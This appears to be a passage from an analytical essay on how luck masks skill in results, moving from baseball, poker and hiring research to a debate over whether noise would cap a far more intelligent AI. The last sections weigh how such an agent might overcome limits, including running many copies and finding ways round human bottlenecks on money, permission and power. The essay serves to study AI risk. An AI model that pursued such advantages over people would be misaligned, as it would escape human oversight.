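That is about a third of 1%. Abelson also put the question to psychologists at Yale, who regularly work with shares of variance. The median of their 61 answers was 25%, about 75 times too high, and only one person guessed too low.

Even a large difference in skill hardly shows in one turn at bat. If half the turns go to a .320 hitter and half to a .220 hitter, the difference between them accounts for only 1.3% of the variance, although the better hitter gets 100 more hits in every 1,000 turns. In a 1986 reply that he never submitted to a journal, the biostatistician James Hanley argues that nobody should find this paradoxical. He compares judging hitters by one turn to judging students by one question picked at random from the 2,000 they answered over four years.

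Luck averages out over more turns at bat. With Abelson's figures, skill's share rises to 24% over 100 turns and to 64% over 550, roughly a full season. Abelson adds that teams usually need several hits close together to score, which magnifies small differences between hitters. Three .320 hitters in a row will all get hits about three times as often as three .220 hitters.

Luck still affects who finishes ahead over a season, though. A hitter whose true average is ten points higher than a rival's will finish behind about 35% of the time. *A Batting Average* makes the same point about on-base percentage in 2003, when Manny Ramirez led Carlos Delgado by .427 to .426, which is no evidence that Ramirez was better at reaching base.

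### The arithmetic of repetition

In two-player poker, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins about 53.3% of matches. The opponent wins 46.7%, so each player's win rate is 3.3 percentage points from 50%. Squaring 0.033 and dividing by 0.25, the variance of a single even match, gives 0.0044, so skill accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in one match. The next table shows what happens if the two keep playing.

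| Matches | Expected lead in wins | Luck in the lead (standard deviation) | Skill's share of variance | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.4% | 53% |
| 25 | 1.7 | 5 | 10% | 63% |
| 105 | 6.9 | 10 | 31% | 75% |
| 400 | 26 | 20 | 64% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 66 | 32 | 81% | 98% |

This square-root rule underlies Grinold's law for investors. The better player wins 53.3% of matches in every row, so the return to skill is the same throughout.

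The 98% figure holds only if the matches are independent. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because a player is out of form for months, a thousand matches are equivalent to only 91 independent ones, and the better player's chance of being ahead drops to about 74%. More matches would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 100 independent ones.

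Opponents must also fail to adapt. If the weaker player works out what is going wrong after 100 matches and plays evenly from then on, the expected lead stays at about 7 wins while the effect of luck on the score keeps growing. After 1,000 matches, the player who had the edge is ahead only about 57% of the time. Poker professionals can look for new weak opponents when this happens, but a company whose rivals copy its methods usually has to find a new edge.

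### Compounding and ruin

The table also applies only if the better player can keep playing after any losing run. A player who stakes the same amount on every match and starts with enough money for ten stakes has a 27% chance of going broke at some point, even with a 53.3% chance of winning each match and no commission. Starting with twenty stakes reduces the risk to 7%. Some skilled players therefore drop out before their results reflect their skill.

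Players who stake a fixed fraction of their money can do much better, because they bet more as they win and less as they lose. The next table shows what $100 becomes after 1,000 even-money bets, 533 of them won.

| Fraction staked on each match | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 2% | $307 |
| 6.6% | $884 |
| 13.2% | $97 |
| 20% | $0.09 |

Under the Kelly criterion, the best fraction to stake for long-run growth is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 6.6%. At twice that fraction, long-run growth disappears, and at three times, or about 20%, nearly everyone loses almost everything. The average result of staking 20% is still almost $50 million because a tiny number of very lucky players become enormously rich, so studying only those winners would make reckless betting look like a good strategy.

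When everything depends on one match, the better player gets no benefit from repetition. Their chance of winning is 53.3%, however many matches the two have played before. The better player also rarely wins a knockout tournament. With 1,024 entrants and ten rounds, a player who wins 53.3% of matches takes the title 0.19% of the time, nearly double the 0.10% for an average entrant. Someone who founds one company or runs for president once is closer to this position than to that of a professional who plays hundreds of thousands of hands.

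### Correcting for restriction of range

Skill's share of variance can also be small because the competitors are too similar. If researchers know how much more skill varies in a wider group, they can estimate the correlation they would find there:

R = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, R is the estimated correlation in the wide group, and u is the standard deviation of skill in the wide group divided by that in the narrow group. If r is 0.2 and u is 2, R is 0.4/√1.12, or about 0.38.

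In the example, results in the narrow group have a variance of 1, and each extra unit of skill raises the expected result by 0.2.

| | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of skill | 1 | 2 |
| Variance in results due to skill | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| All other variance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Skill's share of variance | 4% | 14% |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The return to skill is the same in both groups, but skill's share of the variance is more than three times as large in the group with the wider range of skill. The formula assumes that each extra unit of skill is still worth 0.2 beyond the range in the data and that luck stays the same there. If extra skill stops helping beyond a certain level, the corrected figure is too high.

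### Cognitive ability and job performance

The correction also requires a reliable value for u, and psychologists who study hiring have often had to guess it. They want to know how well a test would predict performance among all applicants, but can observe it only among the people a company hired. For two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter.

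Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the corrections behind such figures were much too large. Most studies test a company's existing employees, who were usually hired on some other basis, such as an interview. If a company hires the top half of applicants by their test scores, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 60% of its original value. If it hires the top half by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 92%. Researchers took this ratio, called u, from the few studies where companies had hired by test score, or inferred it from hiring rates, and then applied it to all the other studies.

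For example, a European meta-analysis used a u of 1.61 to raise the correlation from 0.40 to 0.62, although 78% of its studies had tested current employees. Hunter's figures for a large American data set imply a u of 1.5, but 264 later studies of the same kind gave 1.06. Sackett and colleagues recommend not correcting studies of current employees unless good data are available, since omitting the correction is likely to cause only a small error. Their new estimate for cognitive ability is 0.31, below the 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions.

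The replies mostly dispute that recommendation. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenge the case against correcting studies of current employees in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*. Another critic objects that the new estimate ignores how complex the jobs are. Neither objection shows that the old value of u was right, and the low values from later studies make that value hard to defend.

More recent data suggest an even weaker link. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

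The last column of the next table shows how often the higher-scoring of two random applicants would be the better worker if scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variance | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard figure from 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Twentieth-century data, revised corrections | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Data from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

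The share of variance falls by four fifths from the first row to the last, but the test is still useful. Even with a correlation of 0.22, an employer who hired the top-scoring tenth of a large applicant pool would get workers who perform, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations better than random hires. That is a substantial gain for a company that hires thousands of people.

This dispute also affects how much restriction of range can explain about people in top positions. A selective process narrows the range of a trait only to the extent that it selects for that trait. Sackett and colleagues cite data from 174 American colleges. If these colleges had chosen on admission test scores alone, the share of applicants who received offers would imply a u of 1.54 for those scores. The actual u was 1.2.

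Chief executives seem to be a similar case. If the test scores that Adams and colleagues report for Swedish chief executives follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is roughly four fifths of the population's, which makes u about 1.2. The correction would then raise a correlation of 0.20 to only 0.24. So if cognitive ability predicts little about chief executives' results, restriction of range is a weak explanation for that. It may still matter for other abilities that boards select for more strongly.

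### Whether small effects add up

Psychologists disagree about how far Abelson's argument applies outside baseball. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) think that researchers dismiss small effects too easily, partly because researchers square correlations. If half of all patients recover and half receive a treatment, a correlation of 0.30 between treatment and recovery means that 65% of treated patients recover, compared with 35% of untreated patients. Squaring the correlation makes the same effect sound weak, as "only 9% of the variance".

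Funder and Ozer imagine a friendly student who moves into a dormitory. Suppose that the correlation between her friendliness and the success of any one conversation is 0.05, about the same as for batting skill and a single turn at bat. If she has 20 conversations a day, in less than a month she will have had as many as a player has turns at bat in a season, and they expect her popularity to reflect her friendliness by then.

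Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, warn that psychologists may now be making the opposite mistake of treating every small effect as important. They looked at 48 citations of a recent paper in defence of small effects. In 31, the citing authors used the paper to justify an effect's importance, and none of the citing articles considered any argument against it. Effects can fade or provoke resistance when they recur. For example, people get used to a repeated reward, and someone who notices that others hold a false impression of them may work to correct it. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to say which of these processes they expect and to state the claim in a form others can test.

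Funder and Ozer accept that some effects level off or reverse, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to assume when nobody has checked. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, also demand evidence, pointing out that researchers who study unconscious bias have claimed its small effects accumulate but have not been able to show it.

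The comparison with baseball is also weak because repetition averages out luck but not other lasting differences between people. In Abelson's calculation, batting skill includes every lasting difference between hitters, whereas friendliness is only one of many lasting traits that affect a conversation. Suppose that friendliness accounts for 0.25% of the variance in a single conversation and that wit, looks and other lasting traits account for another 4.75%. After 550 conversations, friendliness accounts for about 5% of the variance in average success, compared with 58% if it were the only lasting trait that mattered. More conversations would not raise its share above 5%. The same kind of limit applies to intelligence in a long career, because ambition, health and family connections last too.

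An effect can also look small because most of the people in the data had no chance to benefit. Primbs and colleagues repeat an analogy with bulletproof vests, which matter a great deal to people who get shot and hardly at all to everyone else. Suppose that in a population of one million, half wear vests, 100 people get shot, and a vest cuts the risk of dying when shot from 50% to 10%. Vests then account for 19% of the variance in deaths among those 100 people, but for about 0.001% in the whole population. They do not think this excuses most small effects in psychology, since psychologists rarely study large groups of people who could not benefit.

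### A large share with a trivial return

Squaring exaggerates differences as well as hiding them. In an example from Funder and Ozer, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime accounts for 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel for 20%, so the dime seems to matter four times as much, though it is worth only twice as much.

Over enough matches, even a negligible edge can account for a large share of the variance in results. If one player wins 50.3% of matches against another, then over a million independent matches skill accounts for about 97% of the variance in their records, and the better player is practically certain to be ahead. The return is still only six more wins than losses per 1,000 matches.

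Skill can also account for most of the variance when it is worth little, provided there is very little luck. Index funds that track the same market hold nearly the same stocks, so their returns differ mostly because some managers keep costs lower. If the standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points a year for costs and 0.01 for everything else, skill accounts for 96% of the variance in returns. A manager one standard deviation better than average saves an investor with $10,000 about $5 a year. Among active American funds, Fama and French's estimates imply that skill accounts for about 12% of the variance in measured performance, but an advantage of one standard deviation is worth about $125 a year to the same investor before expenses.

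## Whether noise would cap a far more intelligent agent

Weak links between ability and results among people are compatible with large returns to skill, but several writers take them as a sign that a far more intelligent AI would have only a modest advantage over humans. Their argument has four steps:

1. If intelligence greatly improved results, the most intelligent people would be far more successful than everyone else.
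2. The most intelligent people are only somewhat more successful.
3. Something other than a shortage of intelligence, such as chance, must therefore limit what people achieve.
4. The same thing would limit a far more intelligent agent.

### Versions of the argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that if a superhuman brain could achieve much more than a smart person in the modern world, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving major outstanding problems. In his view, they are not. He attributes this to their surroundings rather than to noise, because he thinks tools, knowledge and opportunities limit people more than their brains do. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length.

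Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) includes the argument in a list of gaps in the case that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than other people. She also asks how much "headroom" each task has, meaning room for improvement above the human level. Tic-tac-toe has none, and forks are already about as good as they can be. Chaotic systems may leave little because nobody can predict them far ahead. But Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, so she is pointing out an uncertainty more than predicting a cap.

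Unpredictability is central to Barak and Edelman's argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until the most sophisticated method does no better than a rule of thumb. Extra intelligence should therefore help an engineer, whose design others can test before anyone builds it, more than a chief executive, whose strategy takes years to test. They cite test scores from the Swedish army, in which doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Those chief executives nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

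These scores show who gets the jobs, not how well a more intelligent person would do in them. In the same data, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4, so chief executives' ability does rise with company size. One commenter on the essay also doubts that leaders plan further ahead than engineers and scientists. The commenter points out that some mathematical proofs take decades, while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter.

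The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most testable version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI easily outperforms people. They expect many tasks to have a high irreducible error, and believe people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

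### The narrow-range reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply to Chollet, objects that people are too alike to show what much greater intelligence could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and it could not have contained complicated new machinery. If an adaptation needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each part, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex adaptations therefore become universal in a species, and its members differ only in smaller ways.

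Yudkowsky says that Chollet's reasoning could have led an observer of the cleverest chimpanzees to conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and became far better than any human. No person working alone could have reinvented Go strategy and then beaten the champions.

AlphaGo Zero shows that people can be far from the limit in a game they have studied for centuries. But Go suits programs as well as chess does, so the example is weak evidence about noisier activities. The comparison with chimpanzees is weak for a different reason, which is that Grace, like Barak and Edelman, attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge. She contrasts a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water with an average modern American who can order drinks from across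 the ocean. This matters less for AI, because an AI can read most of what people have written, and Grace thinks it would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) go further in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, arguing that her objections either already have answers or disappear after a slight change to the argument for AI risk.

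Grace also disputes that people are nearly identical in ability. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, and users of an online forum guessed that amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. Programs took about 40 years to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. This is good reason to think people differ a lot at chess. But players differ in practice as well as talent, and chess skill is only weakly linked to intelligence, so the range of intelligence could still be narrow. There is also a lot of room above the best humans. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford gives the highest human rating ever as 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600.

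Yudkowsky's most persuasive point is that the career of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, is poor evidence that a brain 100 times larger, thinking a million times faster, would achieve little. Von Neumann could have achieved exactly what he did even in a world where such a brain could achieve a great deal more. But his career is equally poor evidence that such a brain would achieve a lot, because his career would look the same in a world where luck and other obstacles soon made extra intelligence useless. The narrow-range reply therefore weakens the case for a cap without showing that there isn't one.

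### Three curves that fit the same people

A numerical example shows why data on humans may not settle the matter. Suppose that a player one standard deviation better than an opponent wins 53.3% of contests, as in two-player poker. If there is no ceiling and the win rate follows a logistic curve, then:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.132 × gap in standard deviations))

The next table compares this curve with two games in which a coin toss decides some contests. All three give the same result at a gap of one standard deviation.

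| Standard deviations ahead | No ceiling | Coin decides half | Coin decides nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 56.5% | 54.6% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 64.5% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 74.8% | 55.0% |

An agent 20 standard deviations ahead would win nearly every contest in the first game and barely more than half in the last. (The figure of 20 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to place an AI on a scale of human ability.)

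If two people's skills differ by three standard deviations, which is already a wide gap, an observer would need about 420 contests to distinguish the game with no ceiling from the one where a coin decides nine contests in ten, counting a difference of two standard errors as enough. Distinguishing the game with no ceiling from the one where a coin decides half the contests would take nearly 100,000. Both figures assume that the observer knows the skill gap from something other than the results. Business and politics have no such independent measure of skill, and nobody competes in them 100,000 times.

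Elo ratings can't provide the measure either, because the formula behind them assumes there is no ceiling. The win rates for two-player poker come from that formula, so they are not evidence against a ceiling. Direct results between very unequal players would be evidence. If Ann wins 55% of her games against Bob, and Bob wins 55% of his against Carl, the Elo formula predicts that Ann will win 60% of her games against Carl. But if a coin flip decides nine games in ten, she will still win only 55%.

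### Evidence from outside the human range

A very weak competitor can reveal luck in a contest as well as a very strong one can. If a coin decides nine contests in ten, the worst player still beats the best 45% of the time. Researchers could therefore look for a ceiling on win rates by entering beginners, outdated AI models or programs that choose at random, without waiting for a superhuman agent.

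Results against weak opponents, however, can't show how much room for improvement remains. A sensible adult hardly ever loses at tic-tac-toe to someone who moves at random, but a perfect player can't beat that adult either. To measure the room above human level, researchers need an agent that is better than people at the task. Researchers have been able to do this in chess by using engines, but the results don't carry over to running a company.

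Replaying history would help too. Researchers did this for songs in the artificial music markets by starting the same contest eight times, but nobody can rerun a country's history. AI forecasters offer a partial substitute because their developers can wipe their memory. As Hindustan Times explains, a developer can give a program a snapshot of past data, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions. If the new version does much better over thousands of questions, some of the old version's error was reducible.

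Information from after the event can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has matched superforecasters, and recommends live tournaments instead. The claims can also depend on small choices. On 177 past questions, one language model had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Without a statistical adjustment to its probabilities, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

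Estimates of irreducible error can themselves be wrong because the predictor missed a pattern. Yudkowsky gives the example of Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this chance of landing heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

For a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a chance of heads of about one third and has a Brier score of about 0.22 however long it runs. A person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip, even though an analyst might have called the rule's error irreducible. With a fair coin, no predictor who sees only past flips can do better than 0.25, however intelligent. Human events presumably contain both patterns and chance, and failing to find a pattern does not prove that there is none.

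In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander proposes watching whether AI forecasters improve beyond the level of the best humans. If they stop at that level, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If they keep improving, he would expect AI to do the same in other skills. He expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

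A plateau would be less decisive than Alexander suggests, because AI forecasters learn from human writing and could share human blind spots. In his own trial, he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in America would halve by 2040. One AI system consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave 7%. Another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement could mean that all three were near the limit of what anyone can know, or just that they relied on the same kind of evidence.

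### Two predictions and the results of 2026

AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans but have not clearly passed them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead in a tournament that ran from January to April, in which 173 programs answered 297 questions. The ten best programs had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so luck may explain much of their order. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave only a 15% chance that a program would win the summer Metaculus Cup, but one did.

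The claim of parity on ForecastBench also has a weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute explains in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses extrapolation to estimate how they would do on newer questions. These estimates become less reliable over time, and the institute plans to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. Its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

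*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, that is premature, because they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform humans, and so far it has only drawn level. Their prediction also refers particularly to teams, whereas the Metaculus Cup ranks individual entrants. Yudkowsky doubts that human teams add much, and cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Teams probably help more in forecasting, where members can average their answers.

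The prediction may not hold for long. Alexander estimated that in July the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would pass the professionals around the start of 2027. Even a clear AI lead would not show how far above the human level the limit lies.

Persuasion is harder to judge. In the British experiments, AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did and raised more for charity than professional canvassers, which is strong evidence that people were not close to the limit of persuasion in short written conversations. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would have little advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests. Before those experiments, they had objected to a test in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, because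 people often donate willingly. The experiments therefore contradict the reason for the prediction more than the prediction itself.

The results also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their predictions are hard to make precise, because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience. If an AI wins mainly because it can write more in the time available, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether that counts against the predictions.

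*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation of their thesis, points out that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people expected. This is relevant to the danger of election manipulation, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be, because campaigns may have used it poorly or their effects may have cancelled out.

### Ways round noise and their limits

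Even if noise caps an agent's chance of winning each contest, the agent can improve its overall results by competing more often. An agent that wins 55% of independent contests has an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 of them and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. AI is well suited to this because it can run many copies of itself. But extra contests add much less if the copies make the same mistakes or all face the same financial crisis.

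Repetition doesn't help when everything depends on one contest, and the odds are even worse when a plan requires several wins in a row. With a 55% chance at each stage, an agent completes a five-stage plan 5% of the time. With the 93.4% chance from the curve without a ceiling, it succeeds 71% of the time. Barak and Edelman's doubts about elaborate long-term strategies are most convincing for plans like this, although an agent that can change its plan after a setback would succeed more often than these percentages.

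Opportunities can also run out. Alexander asked the developer who had turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would leave him with more than $100 billion. He said no, because his program had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar programs were competing for the rest. A trader can usually bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate such markets. He sells one of these systems, but competition among them would plausibly reduce profits.

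Better information reduces noise. The forecasting company Mantic gives its program data from behind paywalls, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to decide which to use, according to Hindustan Times. The advantage lasts only until rivals buy the same data, and some error is irreducible whatever the data. Rivals may also hide their plans or act unpredictably, as good poker players do.

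An agent may be able to avoid noisy contests. It could leave long-range political forecasting to others and design medicines or write software, where tests quickly show what works. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay similarly argues that an AI needs to find only one kind of complex strategy in which it has a large advantage. But an agent can't always choose its contests. A company that needs a licence from one regulator has to persuade that regulator. The most rewarding contests also attract the strongest competitors.

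Changing the conditions of a contest can make prediction unnecessary. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone from 1517, who could not have recognised that it would cool a house because nobody then understood how pressure affects temperature. A household with air conditioning no longer needs to know which days will be hot. A much more intelligent agent might remove a source of uncertainty by a method people would not think of, though nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

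People can also adapt to more capable AI. Grace describes a future in which people soon become much better at resisting much better advertising, and superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers. Barak and Edelman argue that an independent AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. In chess, a person who plays an engine's moves is as strong as the engine, even though the person contributes nothing. The advantage of an independent AI therefore depends partly on whether people have equally good tools and trust them enough to follow their advice.

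An intelligent agent also needs money, equipment and permission to act. Grace points out that people could refuse to give AI systems property, legal rights or positions of power. Physical work also takes time. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with von Neumann's help. Yudkowsky accepts that such bottlenecks exist but expects intelligent agents to find ways round many of them. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. At that rate, they would still do a year's research in about a week.
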